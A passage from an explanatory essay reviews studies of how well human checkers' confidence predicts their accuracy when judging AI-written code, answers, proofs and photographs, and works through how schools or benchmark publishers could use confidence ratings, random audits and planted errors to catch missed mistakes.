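People who checked answers against the retrieved paragraphs took over a quarter less time than people with the full article and seem to have caught at least as many errors. They also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the three paragraphs did not fully support them. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over the paragraph group was not significant. People were generally less confident about these summary answers, so they had some sense of which answers were hard to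 check.

The study excluded articles on which people had apparently not used their aid. In ordinary use, someone who trusts the AI may never open the source, and would then miss more errors than any of these groups did.

### Programmers and AI-written code

The results for programmers are similar. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that should always be true at that point in the program, such as that a sorted list is as long as the original. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both cases.

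The programmers' confidence could still have some resolution even though its averages on correct and incorrect assertions were similar. Suppose it averaged 4.2 out of 5 when they judged an assertion correctly and 3.6 when they misjudged one, which would be a useful difference. Given their actual accuracy, their confidence would then average 4.04 on correct assertions and 3.89 on incorrect ones, which most people would call similar. The comparison does show that a programmer's usual level of confidence gives little warning that an assertion is faulty.

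More worryingly, poor explanations of the code reduced the programmers' odds of a correct judgement by 42% and also made them more confident. With that drop, a programmer who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 47% of the time. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a chatbot's wrong advice also lowered people's accuracy, while using the chatbot raised their confidence.

AI-written text does not always make checkers more confident. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment, apparently the one by Tufano and colleagues, in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of an AI-written review. They found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they were no more confident. Results on confidence may conflict because a review that lists faults gives readers reasons to doubt the code, while an explanation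 mostly gives them reasons to accept it. No single experiment here compares the two kinds of text.

### Lay people judging photographs

People's confidence tracked their accuracy better when they judged whether photographs were real. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had six AI image generators produce a matching fake of each one. The fakes are certain to be labelled correctly, because the researchers made them. The labels are slightly less certain for the real photographs, which came from public collections and web searches.

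In one experiment, 136 people without forensic training each viewed ten real and ten fake images. They called each image real or synthetic, or said they were unsure, and rated their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain). They were right 64.8% of the time when they gave a definite answer. They accepted 35% of the fakes and rejected 36% of the real photographs.

Accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence of 2 to 82% at 7. The 30% is odd, because guessing between two options should give the right answer about half the time. There may have been few ratings at that level, or the calculation may have counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, although according to the paper its accuracy figures exclude those responses. Either way, the most confident verdicts were much more accurate than the typical one.

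Tan and colleagues describe this confidence as well calibrated, but their figures suggest good resolution and poor calibration. They convert ratings to probabilities by treating 1 as 50% and 7 as 100%. On that scale, the average rating of 5.18 is about 85%, or 20 points above people's accuracy. The average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy is also 20 points, which would happen only if people were overconfident at nearly every confidence level they used. A court could therefore give more weight to a confident verdict than to a hesitant one, but it should not assume that a "completely certain" verdict is correct.

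### Why confidence might work for photographs and fail for reasoning

The fakes varied greatly in quality, and people recognised 93% of those from the easiest generator but 48.5% of those from the hardest. Visible flaws in a bad fake can make viewers both more accurate and more confident, while a good fake gives them little evidence either way. Much of the link between confidence and accuracy may therefore come from mixing easy images with hard ones. If so, the link would weaken as generators improved. Tan and colleagues could test this by comparing confidence with accuracy separately for each generator.

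Unlike a photograph, a written answer can also come with fluent reasons for believing it, which are easy to follow whether or not they are true. If the reasons contain the same mistake as the answer, a reader who finds them convincing will become more confident in a wrong verdict. Poor explanations had that effect on the programmers, and the explanations that Irons and colleagues gave their participants would probably have it on many readers.

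Time taken may also have been a more reliable sign of accuracy with the photographs than with AI answers. People were right on 72% of their fastest fifth of verdicts, which took about 12 seconds, and 61% of their slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. Viewers seem to have taken longer when they could not decide. With AI answers, people may decide quickly just because the explanation is short and clear.

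The contrast is still uncertain because the researchers measured different things. Tan and colleagues reported accuracy at each level of confidence. The studies of extracted facts and assertions reported average confidence for different groups or kinds of item, and these averages can stay the same even when people are less confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones. A fair test would have the same people judge photographs and short AI-written arguments, with about the same share of errors in each set. It would then compare the areas under the curve for the items they passed.

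### Students' trust in AI answers

Two studies of ordinary AI use, mostly among students, did not take the measurements needed to show that trust grows faster than accuracy or that trust responds to errors, though they seem to show one or the other.

Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, gave 23 people at a German university campus four problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to finding the most profitable mix of two products. They compared the share of ChatGPT users who thought the solution was correct with the share of all respondents who got the problem right. The gap grew with difficulty and reached 81 percentage points on the last problem, where the shares were 94% and 13%.

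The 81-point gap is almost certainly wrong. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 11 of the 23 people (48%) solved the last problem, which would reduce the gap to 46 points. It also reports that 93.8% of those who consulted ChatGPT on the second problem thought the solution was correct, but only nine or ten people had consulted it, and no fraction of nine or ten people comes to 93.8%. The figure fits 15 out of 16, so some of those counted had presumably not used ChatGPT. The gap may well grow as problems get harder, as overconfidence usually does, but this pilot cannot show that AI is the cause.

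Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students in Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. For each exchange, the students rated the AI's output as perfect, slightly flawed or seriously wrong, and rated their confidence in evaluating its accuracy on a five-point scale. They rated 82% of the outputs as perfect and only five outputs as seriously wrong. The same student was typically 0.43 points less confident when she saw minor flaws than when she saw none.

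This is the reverse of the faint-image experiments, in which people were more confident when they said they had seen something than when they said nothing was there. Perhaps noticing one flaw made the students wonder what else they had missed. But only 25 students gave both kinds of rating, and many of the problems they described were about the output's fit with their project, not its correctness. The journal also required extra writing whenever a student reported a flaw, which gave busy students a reason to choose "perfect".

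Nobody independently checked whether the outputs were right, so the study cannot show whether the students' confidence was justified. Shakiba and Chaffey could find out by having instructors recheck a random sample of the 790 outputs rated perfect. If the students had given the faulty outputs lower confidence ratings than the rest, they had some sense of where they had missed errors.

### Proofs, papers and scholarly answers

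Experts now check a lot of AI-written research. Most projects where they do this are designed to assess the AI, so they provide little evidence about the checkers' judgement.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had wrongly faulted a proof for omitting a case that the statement did not require. The experts read the judge's analysis along with each proof, so their verdicts were not fully independent of it.

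Any errors that the AI judge missed would be among the proofs it passed. The experts read a random 18 of the 371 proofs that it had classed as correct but different from the human version. Even if all 18 had been sound, a sample that small could not have ruled out, at 95% confidence, errors in as many as 15% of the 371 proofs, or more than 50.

In the evaluation that *RMA* (2026) describes, at least three expert mathematicians judged the AI solutions to each research problem without knowing which system had written them. They could record doubt by marking a solution "inconclusive" instead of correct or incorrect. However, that label covers both a proof with a gap that its author could perhaps repair and a specialised claim that the expert could not settle. An expert who is certain that there is a gap would therefore give the same answer as one who cannot tell whether the proof is right. The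 overall verdict is also "inconclusive" whenever the experts disagree, even if each of them is sure.

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results of a collection of AI proofs from OpenAI. It reports that some gaps in the proofs remain unresolved and that the checking is incomplete. It also includes a correction, and concludes from it that human reviewers' judgements must stay open to revision. As with any check, how strongly the audit supports the proofs depends on how likely the reviewers were to notice an error.

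Some of those proofs also exist in a formal version that a computer can check step by step, which could give researchers a way to judge correctness without relying on another mathematician's opinion. Mathematicians could read the ordinary version of each proof and say how likely it is to be right, and researchers could compare their answers with the results of the computer check. Somebody would still have to confirm that the formal version states the same theorem and follows the same argument, since a true theorem can have a faulty informal proof.

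The largest study here that deals with scientific papers is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, criticisms from the AI model GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

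The study treated the scientists' ratings as the truth, so a false criticism that convinced its rater counted as correct. The AI reviewers supported each criticism with quotations and comments, sometimes from the paper's code, which may have made their mistakes more convincing too. Kim and colleagues could estimate how often false criticisms convinced raters by adding some in the same format and asking the scientists how sure they were of each rating.

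Careful experts can overlook errors they do not expect. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists checked an AI system's answers to scholarly questions against the papers themselves, but the paper discusses an oversight about invented citations. It suggests that the experts did not know how often language models make up references and had little time to check bibliographic details. An expert in that position could be justifiably confident in an answer's science and never think to doubt its sources.

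### Errors in published benchmarks

AI benchmarks are sets of problems with answer keys, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Later corrections to a benchmark show which errors its human checkers missed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, issued a correction to its FrontierMath mathematics problems in June 2026. OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in July. Both found many faulty items in sets already in use.

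These audits can show that the original checking was poor, but they can't show that the checkers were overconfident unless someone recorded their confidence at the time. If an audit finds faults in 60 of 300 approved problems, checkers who had been 80% sure of each one were well calibrated, while checkers who had been 95% sure were overconfident.

As with autopsies, the result also depends on which items are audited. An auditor may start with the problems on which the best AI systems disagree with the answer key, because a faulty key may be why they disagree. This finds errors efficiently but makes the reviewers look worse than they were, so auditors would also need to check a random sample.

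Publishers of new benchmarks could collect the missing information with little extra effort by asking each reviewer for the probability that an item has no fault, storing the answer, and comparing it with the results of any later audit. If an audit found 60 faulty items out of 300, they could also check whether the reviewers had been less sure of those 60 than of the rest.

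## Using confidence reports to choose items for second review

A benchmark publisher who records how sure reviewers are of each item can also use those ratings before any audit, to decide which items to check again. A school can do the same with its graders. Routing means choosing, by a rule, which checked items go to a second reviewer. With confidence ratings it works like this:

1. Checkers rate their confidence in every verdict.
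2. The school sorts the passes from least to most confident.
3. A second reviewer starts with the least confident pass and works up the list until her time runs out.
4. For one trial batch, she reviews every pass, so the school can work out how many errors would have remained if she had stopped earlier.

Suppose graders have passed 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. A second reviewer has time to check 200 and catches 60% of the errors she sees. If she picks 200 at random, about 20 will be wrong and she will catch about 12. Suppose she instead reviews the 200 answers the graders were least confident about. If 40 of those are wrong, she will catch 24. If only 15 are wrong, she will catch 9, which is fewer than she would catch by picking at random.

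Confidence reports can produce the good result even if they separate wrong answers from right ones only modestly. If a grader sorted her passes only into "doubtful" and "sure", and the doubtful fifth contained 40 of the wrong answers and 160 of the right ones, her area under the curve would be 0.61. The History examiners had about the same area under the curve for grades.

The next table extends the example to other amounts of review. The second column is invented, except for the 40.

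| Passes reviewed | Wrong answers among the least confident | Errors left, least confident first | Errors left, random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 24 | 86 | 94 |
| 200 | 40 | 76 | 88 |
| 400 | 62 | 63 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Here 200 routed reviews remove as many errors as 400 random ones. If the reviewer reads everything, the order makes no difference, and the 40 errors she cannot catch remain. In a real trial batch, the school would not know about those 40, because it learns only about the errors she finds.

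Second reviewers also reject some correct answers. Suppose this reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers she reads. If routing by confidence puts 40 wrong answers in her pile, her review removes 24 errors and creates 8. With items chosen at random, it removes 12 and creates 9, and a net reduction of 3 errors is hardly worth the effort.

### Ranking and fixed thresholds

Ranking requires only resolution, so if all of a grader's ratings are 15 points too high, the same answers still come at the bottom of her list. Ranking would also work for Ben, the overconfident grader in the invented example, but a rule to review everything below 80% would miss both of his errors because he never gave a rating below 90%. A fixed threshold works as intended only if the ratings are calibrated or the school knows how to correct them.

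When the ratings are good enough, thresholds have advantages over ranking. A threshold sends more passes to second review when graders have more doubts, while ranking sends a fifth of them whether the batch was easy or hard. If the ratings are calibrated, the school can also estimate the error rate among the passes it doesn't recheck. With a 98% threshold, no more than about 2% of those passes would be wrong.

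Ranking several graders' passes in one list requires their confidence scales to be comparable. Suppose two graders each pass 500 answers, 50 of them wrong. One uses ratings from 60% to 80% and the other from 85% to 99%, so the 200 lowest ratings all come from the first. If each grader's errors are spread over her own ratings as in the table, those 200 answers include 31 wrong ones. The 100 lowest-rated answers from each grader would together include 40.

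But equal quotas are the worse choice if the cautious grader has good reason to be cautious. If she wrongly passed 80 answers and her colleague 20, choosing all 200 answers for second review from her pile would include about 50 of the errors, while equal quotas would include 40. The school needs to know roughly how accurate each grader is to choose between the methods.

### Confidence ratings from AI graders

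A school that uses a language model to grade could accept the grades the model is confident in and send the rest to a teacher. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested whether models' confidence is good enough for this. Seven models judged whether students' science answers met one requirement of a marking scheme. The researchers measured confidence by asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, by running it five times and counting how often it gave the same verdict, and by using the probability it assigned to "yes" or "no".

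The self-ratings were the best calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 17 points, compared with 23 for repeated runs and 24 for word probabilities. But calibration matters less for choosing which grades to review than these gaps suggest. In about 90% of cases all five repeated runs agreed, which counts as 100% confidence, though the models were right only about three-quarters of the time. A school could correct most of that overconfidence by subtracting a fixed number of points, but it still couldn't rank the 90% of grades that share the top score.

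The self-ratings separated correct grades from wrong ones only modestly well, with an average area under the curve between 0.61 and 0.64 for the larger models on the three sets of answers. Across self-ratings and word probabilities together, 86% of scores were above 0.8, so a rule to review everything below 0.8 would have sent at most 14% of the grades to a teacher, although about a quarter of all grades were wrong.

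If a school accepted errors in 5% of its unreviewed grades, it could leave very few grades unreviewed. On one set of short science answers, it could leave 11.5% unreviewed using GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model. The highest figure Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues observed was 19.5%, for Llama-3.3-70B, so teachers would still have to review four grades in five. If the school accepted errors in 10%, it could leave about 20% of that set unreviewed with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with an average of 31% for the four larger models. The best-calibrated model therefore would not save teachers the most time, because the time saved depends mostly on how few errors get the very highest confidence ratings.

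These results combine "yes" and "no" verdicts, so they do not show how well a school could use the ratings to find answers that a model wrongly accepted. All seven models also date from 2024 or 2025. A newer model may grade more accurately, and a school could then accept more of the model's grades without a second review, even if the resolution of the model's ratings stayed the same.

### Taking the more confident of two people

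When two reviewers disagree about an item, one option is to keep the more confident verdict. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested this rule. In the first study, 38 people worked alone, deciding which of two displays contained an odd item and rating their confidence. Koriat then paired them for the analysis. The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Adding a third person raised the figure to 71.9%.

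Koriat first adjusted the ratings so that everyone had the same average confidence and the same spread. Without this adjustment, a habitually confident person could win most of the disagreements. In this study, however, the unadjusted ratings produced the same pattern.

The rule failed when most people were wrong. In another study, Koriat asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included pairs that fool most viewers. On those pairs, the more confident answers were right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 31.9% for the less confident answers. Koriat's explanation is that people draw on much the same clues and feel sure when the clues agree, so their confidence follows the popular answer, whether or not it is right. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may be surer than someone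 who says Canberra.

The rule beat the better member by 3.4 points on the ordinary pairs but lost by 6.7 on the misleading ones. With those figures, it helps overall as long as fewer than about a third of the items are misleading, but nobody has a reliable way to tell which items those are. The Psychologist reports that Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, raised this as an open question about Koriat's results, since anyone who could recognise the misleading problems in advance could follow the less confident person on those.

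In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) tested the same rule and a majority vote on doctors' diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. They used more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, according to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the work. Combining doctors' judgements could beat the best doctor in the group only when the doctors were about equally accurate. If one was much better than the rest, relying on her alone was better. A school that sends an expert's doubtful pass to a novice should therefore not keep the novice's verdict just because he sounds surer.

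The rule also works only if confidence tracks accuracy in the work at hand. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* reports that more confident family doctors were more often right about written cases, but not about actors playing patients. A hospital that tested its routing rule only on written cases might get no benefit from it on the wards.

### Disagreement and predicted difficulty

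Instead of asking checkers how sure they are, a school could have two people grade everything and send their disagreements to a third. If an answer has only one correct mark, a disagreement means that at least one of the first two graders is wrong. But in the example, the school would need 1,000 second readings to find the disagreements, five times as many as it can manage.

Confidence gives some of the same information without extra work. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 102 radiologists who had judged up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed her mind on 21% of them. When the radiologists disagreed with one another about a mammogram, they were less confident in their first diagnosis and more likely to reverse it later, though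 none of them knew what the others had said. The results were similar for 13 physicians who judged 300 images of the lower spine twice.

This held whether the majority was right or wrong. When a radiologist is in doubt, her colleagues would therefore probably be divided, and a second opinion is likely to be useful. They would probably agree with her when she is certain, but they may all be making the same mistake.

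A third option is to predict from the items themselves which ones are difficult. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained a computer model on photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors grade these photographs from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. For more than 20% of the images, the doctors' grades conflicted on whether the patient needed a specialist.

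One of their measures of disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn at random for an image will differ. If a share p₁ of the doctors give the first grade, p₂ the second and so on:

disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²)

If three-quarters choose grade 1 and the rest choose grade 2, the disagreement is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375.

Raghu and colleagues trained a model to predict directly whether doctors would disagree about an image. They proved that the more obvious method, which is to train a model to predict the grades and treat an image as disputed when the prediction is split, is biased. Doctors also know the patient's history, which the model does not see. Suppose two patients have images that look the same, but their histories make it clear that one is healthy and the other is ill. A model trained to predict grades would split its prediction evenly between two grades, implying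 a disagreement of 0.5, though the doctors all agree about both patients. Predicting disagreement directly worked slightly better, with an area under the curve of 0.78 for finding disputed images, compared with 0.77 for the best version of the obvious method.

A further test used a smaller set of images for which three specialists had discussed each case and agreed on a grade. The model's scores identified the images where the majority of individual doctors differed from this agreed grade, with an area of 0.81. Among images where the majority had seen no disease, the area was 0.85. This last test is the closest to finding missed errors, and its result is much better than those for most of the human confidence ratings described so far. The model also ranked images by difficulty about as well as the grades of five doctors would have.

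The doctors did not rate their confidence, so the study cannot show whether the model would have picked out their doubtful cases better than they would have themselves. The specialists who agreed on the final grade could also have made the same mistake as everyone else.

A checker cannot inflate an item's predicted difficulty, but the prediction is the same for every checker, so it cannot show that one grader skipped a line because the telephone rang. She may know that she did and lower her confidence. A school that predicts difficulty well should therefore still ask for confidence, and could test on a trial batch whether ranking items by both finds more errors than ranking by either alone.

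### Confidence scores at scientific conferences

Machine-learning conferences routinely ask reviewers for a confidence score with every review. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reproduce the scale reviewers used at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest such conferences. To give a 5, a reviewer had to be certain, know the related work very well and have checked the details carefully. A score of 3 or lower meant the reviewer had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

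The scale combines certainty, familiarity and effort, so a reviewer who had checked every proof but could not tell whether the result mattered would not know which score to choose. Even without calibration, though, if every reviewer of a paper gives a 3 or lower, nobody claims to have checked the details, and the conference should find someone who will. This rule would not work at CoRL 2023, a robotics conference whose scale appears in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), because a 3 there meant only that the reviewer was fairly confident that the evaluation was correct.

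Reviewers also use the confidence scores differently. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), about an earlier year of the same conference, reports that senior researchers were more confident than PhD students by about a third of a standard deviation. Invited reviewers were also more confident than volunteers, but they did not agree with one another detectably more than volunteers did. That comparison included very few volunteers' judgements and could easily have missed a difference. A conference that sent its least confident reviews for checking would send a larger share of students' reviews than of senior researchers', without knowing whether the students' reviews contained more mistakes.

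The scores do seem to reflect the doubts that reviewers express. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) compared the scores with the text of reviews, including how often reviewers hedged, and found that they matched well. This shows that reviewers mean what they report, but not that the confident ones are right. The same paper found that higher confidence was associated with rejection. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found a similar but weak relationship in 14,359 reviews for ICLR 2023, another machine-learning conference, where reviewers tended to be more confident when they gave papers lower scores (r = −0.115).

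NeurIPS 2021 also let area chairs, who recommended whether to accept each paper, mark a decision as one that might reasonably go the other way. As an experiment, the organisers had two separate committees review a random tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed about 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the marked cases as agreements, the rate fell to 16.0%, or about 62 fewer disagreements.

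The chairs also marked many decisions on which the committees agreed, so this alone doesn't show that their doubts were informative. The published figures imply that chairs marked about 34% of the papers they accepted as posters, the ordinary kind of acceptance, and 18% of those they rejected. If the marks had nothing to do with disagreement, they would still have removed between 34% and 46% of the disagreements in which one committee chose a poster and the other a rejection. They removed about 35%. On this rough calculation, the marks were no better than chance at finding the papers on which another committee would disagree. The chairs may have known more than the data show, because some marks were out of date where chairs had changed a decision without changing the mark.

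### Errors that routing does not reach

In the example with good routing, 60 of the 100 wrong answers are among the 800 that nobody reviews again. If the school rechecks only doubtful passes, it will find errors only there and may wrongly conclude that the confident ones are safe.

The confident misses are also likely to be harder for a second reviewer to catch. In a simple version of Koriat's explanation, each reviewer notices three independent clues about an answer, goes with the majority, and feels sure if all three agree. If an error is ambiguous, each clue has a 50% chance of suggesting that the answer is right, so half of reviewers will miss the error, and a quarter of those will feel sure. If an error is deceptive, that chance is 70% for each clue, so 78% of reviewers will miss the error, and 44% of those will feel sure.

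A single catch rate of 60% for the second reviewer is therefore probably too simple. If she catches 60% of the errors in the doubtful fifth but only 30% of the others, then reading all 1,000 passes removes 42 errors instead of 60. Giving her more time would then achieve less than the school expects, and the school should look for a reviewer who works differently, such as one who trained elsewhere or who solves each problem before reading the student's answer. The new reviewer should also not see the first grader's verdict or confidence, since clinicians find it hard to ignore a diagnosis someone else has suggested.

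Asking the first grader to look again is cheaper than asking a second grader, but less useful. Koriat had people repeat the line and shape judgements a week later. On the ordinary pairs, the more confident of one person's two answers was right 2.7 percentage points more often than the less confident one. When the two answers came from different people, the difference was 6.6 points.

Graders may also learn to avoid the second review. If a rating below 80% leads to extra work or an awkward conversation, a tired grader can write 85%. The designers of the Bosch experiment worried that software teams under pressure would exaggerate their confidence in the same way. Ranking each grader's passes separately reduces the temptation, because a fifth of them will go to the second reviewer however high the ratings are. But the school can't rank the passes of a grader who writes 99% every time.

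Under the Brier score, a grader minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the confidence she actually has. Suppose she believes a pass has a 70% chance of being right. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 99%, it is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99², or about 0.29. This incentive works only if the school also scores some of her confident passes. If it rechecks only the doubtful ones, she can avoid every penalty by never expressing doubt.

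### Random audits and planted errors

In a random audit, the school picks a random sample of the work that graders passed with confidence and has an auditor check it. The auditor should not know how confident the grader was.

Some confident passes may be wrong even if the auditor checks 100 of them at random and finds no errors. If a share p of the confident passes are wrong and she catches every error in the ones she checks, the chance that she finds none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The school can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the confident passes are wrong.

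If the auditor catches only 60% of errors, she would measure a residual error rate of 5% as 3%, so the upper limit rises to about 5%. If the errors graders confidently missed are so deceptive that she catches only 20% of them, the limit rises to about 15%. An audit by someone who thinks like the original graders may therefore reveal very little about the errors that matter most.

In the example, 60 of the 800 confident passes (7.5%) are wrong. An auditor who reads 100 of them and catches 60% of the errors will find four or five on average, and has only about a 1% chance of finding none. An audit of this size should therefore be enough to warn the school that its confident passes are not safe.

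The audit takes time away from routing, but only slightly reduces the number of errors removed. Suppose the school uses 150 of its 200 reviews on the least confident passes, which hold about 32 wrong answers, and 50 on a random sample of the rest. It will remove about 22 errors, compared with 24 without the audit. After two batches like this, it will have audited 100 confident passes.

The NeurIPS experiment was in effect a random audit of a whole conference, and the committees did not know that another committee had the same paper. Most of the disagreements were not clear errors. When the organisers asked the chairs involved, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. The closest cases to missed errors were four papers that one committee accepted although the other had found what the organisers agreed was a fatal flaw. These made up about 1% of the 401 acceptances. If the other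 committee would notice only 60% of such flaws, the true figure would be nearer 1.7%.

The school can measure the detection rate that audits depend on by planting errors. It adds answers it knows are wrong to the pile, as exam boards do with seed scripts, and counts how many each grader catches. It can test the second reviewer and the auditor in the same way. It needs many planted errors to get a precise figure. Someone who catches 14 out of 20 has a detection rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, it runs from about 60% to 79%.

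Planted errors can also be used to test the routing rule directly. If graders report lower confidence on the planted errors they miss than on the items they correctly pass, ranking items by confidence will bring similar errors to the second reviewer. If their confidence is the same on both, she may as well choose items at random.

But planted errors are a fair test only if they resemble real ones. Errors that are easy to invent may be easy to spot, and the school cannot plant a kind of error it has never thought of. It can collect better ones from its own mistakes, such as wrong answers that got past both the grader and the second reviewer and were found only when a student or parent complained.
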